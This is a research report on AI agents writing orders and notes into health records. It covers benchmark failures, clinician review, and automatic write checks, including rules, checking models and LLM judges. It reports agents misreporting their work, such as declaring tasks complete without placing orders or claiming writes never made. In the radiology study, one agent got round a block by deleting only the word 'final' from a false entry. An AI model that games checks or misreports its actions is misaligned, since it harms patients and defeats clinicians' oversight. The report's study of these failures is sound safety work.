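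With independent entry, the clinician enters the critical details before seeing the agent's version. For example, the physician could enter the patient and the dose, and the software would flag any mismatch with the draft. In the trial by Adelman's group, typing a patient's details prevented more wrong-patient orders than clicking to confirm them, and *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which deciding before seeing the AI's advice reduced over-reliance. But some experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* still switched to a wrong answer after first giving their own estimates. Independent entry also reduces the time the agent saves, so it makes most sense for details such as the patient, drug and dose.

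A hospital could also measure its reviewers' attention by planting test errors among the drafts, much as Biro and colleagues did in their simulation. If a clinician signed a planted order, the software would have to keep it from taking effect and tell the clinician immediately. The hospital would need a fair number of tests, because even if reviewers caught 30 of 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 75%. The simulation shows that planted errors can measure attention, but it doesn't show that they improve it.

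Even without new software, a clinician can read the riskiest parts of a note most closely. Based on their census, Fox and colleagues recommend checking allergies and medicines, any examination the note describes, the patient's identity, the diagnosis, and whether the note presents plans as already carried out.

### The case for the signature

Defenders of the signature argue that it keeps responsibility with a person. The World Health Organization holds that humans should make the final decision, as *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) notes. A signed order gives the pharmacist someone to phone and the patient someone who must answer for the decision. It also gives the clinician a strong reason to read the draft because, according to Sánchez, a clinician who follows a wrong recommendation may be liable for the result.

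A clinician who is responsible for a draft can still miss an error in it, and the need to check the draft limits how much time an agent can save. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports for 24 cases. They changed only about 8% of the content but reported no significant time savings, because they still had to check everything they were responsible for. A hospital that expects signed drafts to save a lot of time may in effect be asking its clinicians to check less.

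The defenders also point out that unaided clinicians make mistakes. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians found 11 inaccuracies in AI-written summaries of simulated patient records and 12 in clinician-written ones. AI auditors in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found material discrepancies in all 98 clinician-written notes they compared with transcripts, although no human confirmed that count. But the scribe census cites a study in which 30 raters scored notes from 11 AI scribes below notes from human note-takers on every measure.

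People and AI can also do better together than people alone. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez suggests AI helps in such tasks because a radiologist can quickly inspect the area it marks. Checking a potassium order against four or five results is more like inspecting a marked area than checking a diagnosis that depends on the whole chart is.

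A signature can therefore be worthwhile even if it misses many errors. In the example, 100 signed drafts contain 0.8 errors. If a clinician writing the same 100 orders alone would make one error, the agent and reviewer together do slightly better. If the reviewer catches only a third of the agent's errors, 1.3 remain, and the clinician would do better alone. A hospital can't tell which case it is in without measuring how often its clinicians make errors on the same task when working alone.

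The total also doesn't show how differently physicians' and agents' errors can spread. A tired physician might get one dose wrong, while an agent that misreads the hospital's potassium scale could repeat the mistake in every draft. A reviewer who catches the mistake once can have the agent corrected for every later patient, but one who finds it plausible may keep signing drafts that contain it.

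## How often do agents write the wrong thing in tests?

The estimate of signed errors in the previous section assumed that 2% of an agent's drafts are wrong, but agents usually fail test tasks more often than that. These failure rates don't directly measure wrong writes, because an agent can fail a task without writing anything wrong or pass one without writing safely. Researchers run these tests on simulated records, so a wrong order harms nobody. Most of the records come from American patients.

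### Short tasks

The 300 tasks in MedAgentBench, the test by Jiang and colleagues, fall into ten types, five of which can involve a write. In one the agent enters a measurement, in another it places a referral, and in three, including the potassium task, it must order something only if a laboratory result is low or out of date. The agent has eight rounds of requests to finish each task. It gets only one attempt because, Jiang and colleagues reason, a single wrong action can have serious consequences.

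*Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, describes an early 2025 test in which 12 models scored between 4% and 69.67%. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, which is now several generations old.

Chen, Postelnik and colleagues reached 91% with GPT-4.1 in *MedAgentBench v2*, largely by changing the program around the model. The original agent had to write out each web request itself and often got the format wrong. The new one had ready-made functions, a calculator, a form for its final answer and instructions to plan before acting. Some of the gain may come from the newer model, but many of the original agent's failures were evidently clerical errors.

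The score rose to 98% when the agent's instructions for every task also included short corrections based on its past failures. A model wrote the corrections for a sample of failed tasks by comparing the agent's answers with the expected ones. A hospital has no answer key, so clinicians would have to supply the corrections and make sure the agent learned correctly from them.

Chen and colleagues also created 300 new tasks, which a physician chose from a model's suggestions. A researcher who had not seen the tasks ran the agent on them without adjusting it, and it completed 266 (88.67%). The 88.67% rate probably predicts the agent's performance on unfamiliar work better than 91% does, because the team had designed the agent around the failures on the original tasks.

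### What the mistakes look like

Some of the mistakes would be serious on a ward. Before it had the notes, the agent sometimes ordered replacement potassium whatever the patient's level was, and unnecessary potassium can be dangerous. It also ordered the follow-up blood test for patients with normal potassium, which is a nuisance. The instruction was to replace potassium if it was low and to "pair" the order with a test the next morning, which a person could misread too.

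In other tasks, the agent failed to stop a drug. In one, it had to find duplicate orders for heparin, a blood thinner, and discontinue the older one, but it lacked the knowledge to do so. In another, it had to stop drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. It cancelled one order for ondansetron, an anti-nausea drug. It missed a second order that named the drug only in free text, without a code, so a nurse in a real hospital would have kept giving the drug.

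The heparin task also shows a weakness in the grading, because an agent could pass it without stopping the original order. Chen and colleagues write that the agent only needed to issue an order for the same drug with the status "cancelled", but the agent's only function for this creates a new entry. On an ordinary FHIR server, the original order would stay active beside the new, cancelled one, and the patient would still get both doses of heparin.

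Other failures had no clinical meaning. When a patient had no recent heart rates, the agent failed because it gave one code for "no data" and the grader required two. The instructions could also be ambiguous. One task was to order a new diabetes test if the last result was more than a year old, but the instructions didn't cover patients who had never been tested. The agent ordered the test for some of these patients and not for others.

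### Writes that never reach the record

An agent can pass MedAgentBench without its order ever reaching the health record. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Same Patient, Different Order* that restarting the test's record server takes about 90 seconds, so the benchmark sends it only reads. When the agent writes, the benchmark checks that the text is in a readable format, replies that the write succeeded, and discards the text. The grader later judges the order from the transcript.

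To find out what this conceals, Bellibatlu and colleagues sent the same referral to the real server at two addresses that their agents had used:

```
address                 real server       benchmark's reply
/fhir/ServiceRequest    order created     success
/fhir/                  order rejected    success
```

With the second address, a real patient would have no referral, but the agent would report that it had made one. A real server would have returned an error, and the agent might have corrected the address and tried again. The test therefore hides both the failure and the agent's ability to recover from it. This does not seem to have inflated the passing scores, since in 251 passing runs no agent sent an order to an address that a real server would refuse.

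Because MedAgentBench discards writes, an agent that checks its work by searching for the order it has just placed would find nothing. It might then reasonably place the order again.

### Long tasks

In PhysicianBench, the server carries out the agent's writes, and the grader checks the record for the results. Liu and colleagues adapted its 100 tasks from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a specialist reads a patient's chart and answers a primary care doctor's question. Eleven physicians checked the tasks. In a typical task, the agent must gather the patient's history, make a decision, place the orders and write a note.

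Each task has several checkpoints, with 670 across all tasks, and the agent must pass every checkpoint in a task to complete it. In May 2026, the best model, GPT-5.5, completed 46.3% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 came second with 31.7%, and the best model with downloadable weights, DeepSeek V4-Pro, completed 18.7%.

The all-or-nothing rule makes these scores look worse than the agents' individual steps. With an average of 6.7 checkpoints per task, an agent that passed each one 89% of the time, independently of the others, would complete only about 46% of the tasks:

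```
0.89 ^ 6.7 = 0.46
```

A clinician who reviews the agent's work could fix a single missed step in a few seconds, provided that they notice it.

One of the failed tasks concerned a 69-year-old woman whose adrenal glands made too little cortisol, a hormone the body needs to cope with stress. She had written to say she was tired and her blood pressure was unstable. Claude Opus 4.6 found the relevant parts of her chart but wrongly concluded from one high hormone result that she had Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands themselves fail. Her condition had a different cause and did not affect aldosterone, the hormone that controls salt and potassium.

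The agent recommended fludrocortisone, a drug that replaces aldosterone. The patient did not need it, and it can raise blood pressure and lower potassium. The agent also included an urgent cardiology referral in its plan but never created one. The agent passed two of the six checkpoints.

The missing referral is an example of the most common failure in action execution, Liu and colleagues' category for the orders themselves. The agent writes the correct action in its note but never places the order. A doctor who later reads "urgent cardiology referral" in the plan will probably assume that cardiology has received it. AI scribes made a similar mistake when they recorded plans as completed actions, but an agent with write permission could have carried out the plan.

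Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 rarely reached an outright wrong conclusion. More often they left out a detail, such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a warning. GPT-5.5 did better partly because it searched the record more, making about 42 function calls per task compared with 25 for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 said one patient was not taking a type of stomach medicine that was on the patient's medication list. Kimi-K2.6 also made about 42 calls per task but completed only 17% of the tasks, so searching more does not guarantee success.

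### Newer models

*InclusionMed* (November 2026) evaluated 22 newer models on PhysicianBench and four other medical tests. It examined in detail the failures of the ten models with the best overall results, including Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Together, these ten failed 912 of 6,700 PhysicianBench checkpoints, or about 14%.

The models failed most often at the checkpoints for orders. The median failure rate there was 17.4%, so roughly one in six of the writes that a task called for was missing or wrong. Documentation had the next highest rate, at 14.6%. Clinical reasoning still accounted for about half of all failures (51.4%, against an average of 50.4% in May), mainly because the test has more checkpoints for reasoning than for anything else. Eight of the ten models did worse at planning and carrying out treatment than at assessment and diagnosis.

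These figures are a strong reason to judge reading and writing separately, because a model can understand a case well enough to help a physician and still fail to turn its conclusion into the right orders.

Agents are improving quickly on other healthcare tasks. In *HealthAgentBench* (2026), a suite of 75 tasks in several kinds of healthcare setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 43 (57.3%), while the earlier Opus 5 completed 24 (32%). GPT-6 Astra completed 38. Each model attempted each task only once, so a difference of a few tasks could be luck.

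### The same task, five times

A single attempt also cannot show whether an agent would do the same thing again. Liu and colleagues ran each PhysicianBench task three times. GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once on about 57% of the tasks but all three times on only 28%, so on more than a quarter of the tasks it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

Bellibatlu and colleagues looked beneath the pass or fail and compared the orders themselves. They took 50 MedAgentBench tasks that can involve a write and ran each one five times with identical inputs. An invented set of results for one potassium task shows what they were looking for:

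```
run 1   potassium 30 mEq   sent to the medication address
run 2   potassium 30 mEq   sent to the medication address
run 3   no order
run 4   potassium 20 mEq   sent to the medication address
run 5   potassium 30 mEq   sent to the general address
```

Run 3 leaves the patient untreated, run 4 gives a different dose, and a real server would reject run 5. The researchers defined six measures to distinguish such cases. The table shows the results for two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, at a setting that allows some randomness in word choice.

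| Measure | A task counts if, across its five runs, | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-set divergence | the orders differ in any way | 43 of 43 | 10 of 20 |
| Omission split | some runs place an order and others place none | 26 of 43 | 4 of 20 |
| Endpoint divergence | orders go to different addresses | 12 of 43 | 8 of 20 |
| Clinical-content divergence | the drug, dose, test code or recorded value differs | 28 of 43 | 0 of 20 |
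| Trajectory divergence | the agent takes different steps | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| Verdict instability | the benchmark passes some runs and fails others | 21 of 43 | 0 of 20 |

The totals of 43 and 20 are the numbers of tasks in which the model placed an order at least once. Llama's orders varied across the five runs in every one of its 43 tasks. Any two of its runs on the same task differed 78% of the time, or 33% with the randomness turned almost off.

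Much of this variation did not show in the benchmark's score. In 22 of Llama's 43 tasks, the orders varied between runs but the result was the same, nearly always a fail. The omissions were also easy to miss. In the tasks where Llama placed orders on some runs and not on others, it placed none in 72 runs and declared the task finished in 61 of them. Placing no order was sometimes correct, and the researchers did not separate these cases from the true omissions.

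Both models are small, and the researchers compressed them to run on one ordinary graphics card. They chose them because a hospital could run them without sending patient data to an outside company. Llama passed only 18% of its runs at the more random setting, and the agents used the original program, which made them write their own web requests. Whenever an agent passed all five runs of a task, it placed the same orders each time. The experiment therefore shows that weak agents fail in inconsistent ways, and a leading model might be far more consistent. The drop from 57% to 28% on PhysicianBench suggests that in May 2026 the leading models still succeeded inconsistently, but nobody compared their orders between runs.

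Turning off randomness may not make a model's answers consistent. On a private machine handling one request at a time, both models gave identical answers every time. When the machine was also handling other requests, four of 12 combinations of model, settings and prompt produced more than one answer. The wording changed in those cases, but the researchers did not check whether a medical order would also change.

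A hospital that tests an agent before using it should therefore repeat each task. If the agent omits an order in one run out of five, a single test will miss the problem 80% of the time. Even five runs will miss it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

### Writing to the wrong person's record

The write tasks in MedAgentBench and PhysicianBench identify the patient by record number. In practice, a physician might ask for "Mrs. Silva's potassium", and the agent would have to find the right Mrs. Silva. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite *Clinical agents fail silently on patient identity* (Klang et al., 2026), in which clinical agents acted without noticing errors in the patient's identity.

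In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how such a mistake can happen, using online shops and other services rather than hospitals. In their first experiment, the user asked for something that could not be undone, such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation, when two reservations matched the name. The researchers varied what the search function returned. The table shows how often agents went ahead without asking which reservation the user meant.

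| What the search returned | 36 earlier models | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| One reservation, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93% to 100% |
| One reservation and a note that others may match | 79% | 3% to 14% |
| One reservation and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |

When shown a count of two reservations, the newest models tested (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) always opened the second reservation and never cancelled either. Most of the earlier models ignored the count, even though they could usually report it when the researchers asked. But when the search gave no sign of a second reservation, the newest models went ahead with the cancellation almost every time. They had no reason to do otherwise, and a more capable model would have the same problem.

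The second experiment used a well-known test of customer service agents. The test's function for finding a customer by name and zip code returns only the first match, which had never mattered because no two customers in the test's tasks shared both. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and zip code to 87 tasks. When the function returned the added customer, 13 earlier models changed the wrong person's account in about a quarter of conversations, usually without questioning whose account it was. Two of the newest models, tested on 40 of the tasks, did so in about one in five conversations.

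The researchers then tried other ways for the function to handle two matches. In these conversations, the customer knew their street address and would give it if asked. For the first three functions, the figures are averages over conversations with the other customer first in the shop's list and conversations with that customer second.

| What the function does | Wrong account changed | Other customer's data revealed | Task completed |
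|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the first match | 12.9% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| Returns every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Returns every match with part of the address hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Asks for the street and returns only the account that fits | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

When only one customer had that name, the models completed 66.0% of the tasks, so the street check did not reduce the number of tasks completed. Hiding part of the address worked less well than the table suggests, because in nearly two thirds of those conversations the agent read out the other customer's street name while asking which account was meant.

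These rates do not apply to hospitals, because the researchers put a second matching patient into every conversation. Few hospital searches would return two patients with the same name and date of birth, but a large hospital runs many searches. Clinicians place about 58 of every 100,000 orders for the wrong patient, mostly after an interruption. An agent is not interrupted in that way, but it could choose the wrong patient whenever its search function does not show the right one.

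A hospital can check for this fault before it lets an agent write. A FHIR search response can include the total number of matches and a link to further results, but the function that passes the response to the model may leave both out. Zhao and colleagues had a model examine the code of 418 search functions for agents. Of the functions from general toolkits that limited the number of results, about two in five gave no sign that more existed. Nearly all of them returned at least ten results, so they would show both patients when two share a name, but they could still leave out the newest potassium result of a patient with hundreds of results. Chen and colleagues limited their agent's searches to 200 entries and acknowledge that some of its errors may have come from data it never received.

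The best protection is to make the search function require a second detail, such as the date of birth or record number, before it returns any patient. If the physician starts the agent from an open chart, a "patient" scope makes the search unnecessary.

### What the physician tells the agent

A physician may also give the agent wrong information. In another part of the experiment, the user made a claim that the record contradicted. For example, the user asked the agent to delete a folder and said it was empty when it held one file. Similarly, a physician might ask the agent to order potassium and say the patient has no other potassium orders when the record shows one.

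Zhao and colleagues examined 27 earlier models that reliably acted when the user correctly said the folder was empty. When the record showed one file, these models went ahead in 28% of cases if the user had called the folder empty, and in 67% if the user had said nothing about its contents. Making the claim reduced these errors, apparently because the models treated it as something to check. The newest models never acted on a false claim of this kind.

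Claims about other records had the opposite effect. When the user said that there was only one reservation for Sophia Silva but the search counted two, earlier models cancelled the one they saw 78% of the time, compared with 65% when the user said nothing. A physician may therefore help the agent catch an error by stating an assumption about the patient's own chart, but may make an error more likely by saying that no other patient has the same name.

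The researchers also gave 13 earlier models a way to undo the action. Models that had been holding back now acted more often, and most of them usually did not mention the second match. Draft orders are also reversible, so an agent might choose the patient for a draft less carefully, and the clinician who signs it would not know there had been a choice.

### From a test score to a live record

Working in live records could be harder for agents than these tests. Chen and colleagues point out that test instructions state every condition, while a busy physician might write "replete K" (replace potassium) and expect the agent to know the hospital's dosing scale. Each PhysicianBench task starts with a fresh copy of the record that nobody else is using, but on a ward, a nurse may correct an entry or a second physician may order the same drug while the agent is working.

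In other ways, hospitals are more forgiving than the tests, which have no order checks, pharmacist or nurse to stop a bad order and no clinician to notice a missing referral. PhysicianBench also consists of questions that primary care doctors found hard enough to send to a specialist, so an agent limited to potassium replacement should fail less often. No physicians took the test under the same conditions, and some would surely miss a checkpoint too, so a score of 46% doesn't show that the agent is worse than a doctor.

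The overall scores also combine failures that a hospital would want to count separately. An agent fails the task whether it orders an unneeded drug, forgets a referral or leaves a warning out of its note. Grading can also miss errors. Many PhysicianBench checkpoints for orders test whether the expected order exists, which would not detect a second, harmful order. *MedHarnessBench* (2026), which reuses the PhysicianBench tasks, partly addresses this by separately recording what the agent proposed, what the server did and how the grader judged it. A hospital could use that record to count unrequested writes.

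Even a perfect score would leave much doubt about an agent's error rate, because the tests are small compared with a hospital's workload. MedAgentBench has 150 tasks that can involve a write. If an agent made no errors in 150 independent tasks, its true error rate could still be as high as about 2%, by a standard rule that divides three by the number of trials. At 100 writes a day, that would be two wrong writes a day. The real uncertainty is greater, because the 150 tasks are variations on only five. By the same rule, a hospital would need about 3,000 varied tasks without an error to show that an agent makes fewer than one error in 1,000 writes.

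## Which automatic checks on an agent's writes have been tested?

A hospital that expects an agent to get some writes wrong can have software test each one before it takes effect. Such a write check sits between the agent and the record:

```
agent proposes:   potassium chloride, oral, 20 mEq, patient 123
write check:      allow, or block and return a reason
record:           saves the order only if the check allowed it
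```

Researchers tested three kinds of automatic check in 2026, but only on simulated records and mainly with notes and simple orders. Fixed rules compare a proposed write with facts that software can look up, such as the patient number. A second language model can read the proposed write alongside the chart and judge whether the chart supports it. If a check blocks a write, the agent can usually revise it and try again. Software can also compare the record before and after a write to see whether it was saved.

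### Rules written as code

A hospital can instruct an agent to confirm the patient's identity before every order, but a language model does not always follow instructions. If ordinary software outside the model enforces the rule, no order goes through without the confirmation. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) calls such rules symbolic guardrails and describes six types. The table applies them to the potassium order.

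| Type of rule | What it could do |
|---|---|
| Check of the request | Reject the order if its patient number differs from the open chart |
| Required format | Reject an order without a dose or a route |
| Required sequence | Block the order until the agent has read a potassium result |
| Control of information | Keep other patients' data from reaching the agent |
| Fixed confirmation | Have ordinary software, not the model, ask the physician to confirm |
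| Fixed reply | Show a standard summary of what the record saved, not the model's own account |

Hong and colleagues had AI models write 88 safety requirements for an agent working in MedAgentBench. Of the 57 that concerned the agent's own behavior, they judged 34 enforceable in code, and all but five of those needed only simple checks. Code could not enforce the other 23, such as instructions to stay neutral or never to invent information.

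The researchers then built 23 of the enforceable rules and tested them with GPT-5 on the benchmark's 300 tasks. Without the rules, the agent broke at least one of them in 39% of tasks when it wrote its own web requests, and in 23% when it had ready-made functions. When the rules were enforced, the agent could not break them, because the software that had counted violations now blocked them. The agent completed 67% of the tasks with the rules, compared with 64% and 59% in the two setups without them. The 3-point difference could be due to chance, but the 8-point difference probably isn't. Hong and colleagues suggest that the agent did better because each block came with a reason, which helped it correct the write.

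The rules also held when simulated users tried to talk the agent into breaking them. When the agent had ready-made functions but no rules, it complied in 62% of 50 such tasks. Text that sways the agent does not change the rules, so fixed rules also offer some protection against malicious instructions hidden in documents.

An agent could follow all 23 of these rules and still order a dangerous dose. The researchers, who are software engineers, left out ten enforceable requirements because they had no medical expert to specify details such as which dosage units suit which drugs. For the potassium order, those details matter more than most of the rules the researchers built, and a hospital's pharmacists would have to supply them.

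### When a precise rule checks the wrong thing

Writing rules by hand is slow, so Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, had a language model translate the same 88 requirements into Cedar, a programming language for permissions. Ordinary software then checked the translation for syntax errors and contradictions, and another model compared its meaning with the original. In plain words, one of the rules against mixing up patients reads:

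```
forbid  any request
when    its patient is not the first patient
        the agent opened in this session
```

Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs from each of Hong and colleagues' setups and counted how often each rule would have blocked a request.

| Rule | Blocks |
|---|---|
| Restate who the patient is and get confirmation before writing | 416 |
| Stop after a function returns an error | 346 |
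| Do not write for a patient the agent has not looked up | 175 |
| Do not backdate an entry without permission | 174 |
| Do not enter the same thing twice | 89 |
| Keep to one patient per session | 50 |
| Give complete dosing instructions | 10 |
| Have the user confirm an allergy review before a drug order | 3 |

Depending on the setup, the rules would have blocked between 94% and 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to write anything. A hospital could get almost the same result by making the agent read-only. But in live use, an agent could respond to a block by asking for the missing confirmation, so it might still finish much of its work. Mondl and colleagues did not measure how much work an agent could finish this way, or how many of the blocked writes were correct.

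Some rules also check less than their names suggest. The allergy rule looks for a phrase in which the user confirms reviewing the allergies, but it never compares the drug with the patient's allergy list. The duplicate rule compares an order only with the agent's earlier writes in the session, so it would miss a duplicate of a potassium order that a physician placed an hour before.

Another rule, copied from Hong and colleagues' software, rejects any drug order whose status is not "active". That suits the benchmark, but in a hospital that allows agents only to draft orders, the rule would block every permitted draft and let forbidden active orders through. Cedar's tools can show that a set of rules is free of contradictions, but someone who knows how the hospital works has to decide whether the rules are right.

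### Six agents in a simulated radiology department

The most thorough test of write checks in a clinical setting comes from Charité, a university hospital in Berlin. For *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) wrote 48 scenarios about invented patients. Depending on the scenario, the agent had to record a finding and who had been told about it, prepare the radiology section for a tumor board (a meeting where specialists plan cancer treatment), or update the status of a recommended follow-up scan. The agents wrote documentation and requests for clarification, not drug orders.

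For 43 of the scenarios, the researchers made a second version in which one document contained a plausible but misleading statement. For example, a letter from another hospital listed a collapsed lung on the left when the department's own report listed it on the right. None of these statements was an instruction to the agent. Six agents each ran all 91 versions under three setups, for a total of 1,638 runs.

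In the first setup, the system ran only its standard checks, such as whether the agent's role allowed the action and whether an entry mixed up two patients. The second added 11 fixed rules. They checked, for instance, whether a cited document existed, was the current version and belonged to the right examination, and whether the record documented an event the agent claimed had happened. The third also had a language model, Gemma-4-31B, compare every write that passed the rules with all the documents the agent could open.

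Software scored each run against a reference that three radiologists had agreed on. A serious error was one that could immediately affect the patient's care, such as ruling out a finding that was present.

| | Standard checks only | With rules | With rules and checking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a serious error | 19.4% | 16.7% | 13.2% |
| Same, without a misleading document | 14.9% | 11.5% | 8.3% |
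| Same, with a misleading document | 25.0% | 21.6% | 17.4% |
| Runs completed correctly | 60.1% | 63.4% | 64.9% |
| Blocks | | 196 | 595 |
| Blocks that were justified | | 71 (36%) | 191 (32%) |

Together, the rules and the checking model removed about a third of the serious errors. The effect of the rules alone could be due to chance. The averages across agents come from an exploratory analysis, and the results for individual agents were too uncertain to show that any one agent improved.

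The choice of agent made a bigger difference than the checks did. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made a serious error in 7.3% of runs with only the standard checks, while GLM-5.3 made one in 14.6% even with the rules and the checking model. A Claude model helped draft the scenarios, which may have given Sonnet an advantage.

### An embolism that nobody had reported

One run shows how a rule can help. A patient had a planned CT scan to follow up an enlarged aorta, and the scan unexpectedly showed a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that can kill within hours. Nothing in the record showed that anyone had told the referring doctor. The record also held a chest X-ray report from the day before, which noted that staff had phoned through its own finding, fluid around the lung. GLM-5.3 had to record what the CT showed and who knew about it:

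```
calls 1-9   reads the task rules, the reports and the documented events
call 10     tries to save:  embolism, not communicated
                            fluid around the lung, communicated
            BLOCKED: the cited report belongs to another examination
call 11     saves the overview without the fluid
call 12     asks for someone to tell the referring doctor
            about the embolism
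call 13     reports the task complete
```

If the first version had gone through, a reader could have assumed that someone had already discussed the CT with the referring doctor, and the patient might have waited for treatment. With only the standard checks, the same agent finished this case without asking anyone to pass on the CT findings, which was a different serious error. Because agents vary from run to run, the comparison doesn't prove that the block prompted the request in call 12.

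In another case, a rule blocked an incorrect entry, but the agent still saved the error. An image-analysis program had flagged a possible embolism on a new CT scan, and the department's own report was still a draft. The agent relied on a scan done two days earlier at another hospital, which had shown no embolism, and recorded the embolism as "definitely absent", citing a final report. The rule blocked the entry because no final report existed. The agent then deleted the word "final" and saved the rest of the entry.

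Eminovic and colleagues found a serious error in 41 of the 170 runs (24%) that included at least one justified block. An agent that can revise a blocked write may remove only the detail that triggered the block. A hospital could have a person review any order that an agent revises this way.

The checks missed the misleading documents for a similar reason. Agents opened the altered document in 83% of the runs that had one, whether or not they went on to make a serious error. They cited it as the source for 58% of the wrong statements, so they had mostly read it and believed it. A rule can confirm that the letter from the other hospital exists and concerns this patient, but it cannot detect that the letter names the wrong side.

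The timing of errors also affects where to put a check. Of 502 serious violations, 45% arose when the agent wrote its entry and 55% when it reported the task complete, often without asking a question that the case required. A hospital that checks only the orders would miss an agent that closes a task too early. Eminovic and colleagues suggest that a person confirm before an agent closes a task, and that software flag any statement that conflicts with another document.

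### What unnecessary blocks cost

About two thirds of the blocks in the Charité study stopped a correct write. In the setup with rules alone, one rule caused half of the unnecessary blocks because it rejected any claim about status for which the researchers had not defined a check. The problem was worst for the most accurate agent, Claude Sonnet 5.5, for which only 4 of 35 blocks by the rules were justified. As with alerts, a larger share of blocks will be false when errors are rarer, but that can't be the whole explanation, because 8 of 13 blocks were justified for GPT-6.1 Sol.

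Together, the rules and the checking model produced 404 unnecessary blocks in 546 runs, and about 34 fewer runs ended in a serious error. That is roughly 12 unnecessary blocks for each run that avoided a serious error, although the checks also prevented some less serious errors.

Clinicians override most alerts, but the Charité agents could not override a block. They had to revise the write, which they could do twice, so a false block mostly just used extra computing time. The share of tasks they completed correctly did not fall, but a correct entry sometimes never reached the record. In the case of the collapsed lung, the checks wrongly blocked MiniMax M3's summary four times, and the agent finished without saving it, an omission that hospital staff might not notice.

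False blocks can also cause alert fatigue if the hospital sends blocked writes to a person. About one in three blocks was justified here, compared with one in six alerts in the earlier example of 1,000 orders.

Before a hospital lets an agent write anything, it can count how many acceptable writes a check would wrongly block. Wu and colleagues plan to replay a fixed set of past cases through ClinGuard at each site. They would measure how many unsafe proposals it stops, how many acceptable ones it lets through and how long it takes. They then plan to run a trial at Duke Health with live data and real workflows.

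### A second model as reviewer

Language models can catch errors of meaning that fixed rules miss. In another Charité run, Claude Sonnet 5.5 tried to record the workup of a lung nodule as complete, although the nodule had grown from 12 to 17 mm and the latest report recommended a biopsy. The checking model blocked the entry because it included an invented quotation from the report. The agent corrected the quotation but kept the claim, and the checking model blocked the entry again because it contradicted the recommendation, after which the agent submitted a correct third version.

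A more capable checking model did not help further. Eminovic and colleagues replaced Gemma with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the checker for two of the agents. Sonnet blocked writes about half as often, but serious errors did not fall and the share of justified blocks stayed about the same. They tried this only once, so a modest benefit is still possible. The remaining errors may have looked well supported to any reader of the chart.

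*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested which errors a reviewing model misses. The study took 193 correct runs on MedAgentBench tasks and made 416 copies, each with one planted error. Six models then judged the originals and copies separately, without being told which was which. A model that flags everything as unsafe would catch every error, so the study measured how much more often the models flagged a faulty copy than its correct original.

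| What the judges received | Extra flags, error not visible in the answer | Extra flags, error visible in the answer | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task and the agent's final answer | None | None | 54% |
| Also the agent's requests to the record | 46 points | 16 points | 39% |
| Also the record's responses | 81 points | 68 points | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 81 points | 59 points | 6% |

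Judges that saw only the agent's final answer did no better than guessing and raised false alarms about more than half of the correct runs. Seeing the record's responses made the biggest difference, because without them a judge has nothing to compare a reported potassium of 3.2 with. Seeing the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it made the judges worse at noticing misreported values. A hospital that uses a model to check writes should therefore have ordinary software send the model the relevant results directly from the record, rather than rely on the agent's account of them.

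Ghafouri also compared the judges with the benchmark's grader and with fixed rules that had access to the record. The table shows the share of planted errors each caught.

| Planted error | Grader | Rules | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit, such as mg for mEq | 100% | 30% | 100% |
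| Order that ignores the laboratory result | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Result misreported | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| Write claimed but never made | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All errors | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The grader accepted all 38 runs in which the agent ordered a drug or test without the laboratory check that should have come first, because it looks at the order, which was the same as in the correct run. Agents sometimes skip this check on their own, without the error being planted. Among 587 unaltered runs that the grader accepted, the rules flagged nine in which the agent correctly placed no order but never looked up the result that justified that decision. On a ward, an agent that doesn't check potassium will make the wrong decision when a patient's potassium is low.

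The rules and the judges missed different errors, and together they caught 97%. They did not need the grader's answer key, which a hospital would not have. But this result is weak evidence of how often they would block correct writes. Ghafouri had chosen the correct runs partly because they passed these same rules, so the rules could not raise a false alarm about them. The judges also reviewed whole runs after the agent had finished. A write check has to run earlier, so it cannot catch the agent later claiming to have done something it didn't do.

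Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs contained an error, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct. At 5%, the figure would be 63%. All six judges together did only slightly better than the best one alone, and they tended to miss the same errors.

MedGemma, a medically trained version of Gemma, failed as a reviewer to flag four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the general version of the same size flagged all nine. In nine of 40 "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri examined, the judge had noted that the reported value contradicted the record but still let it pass.

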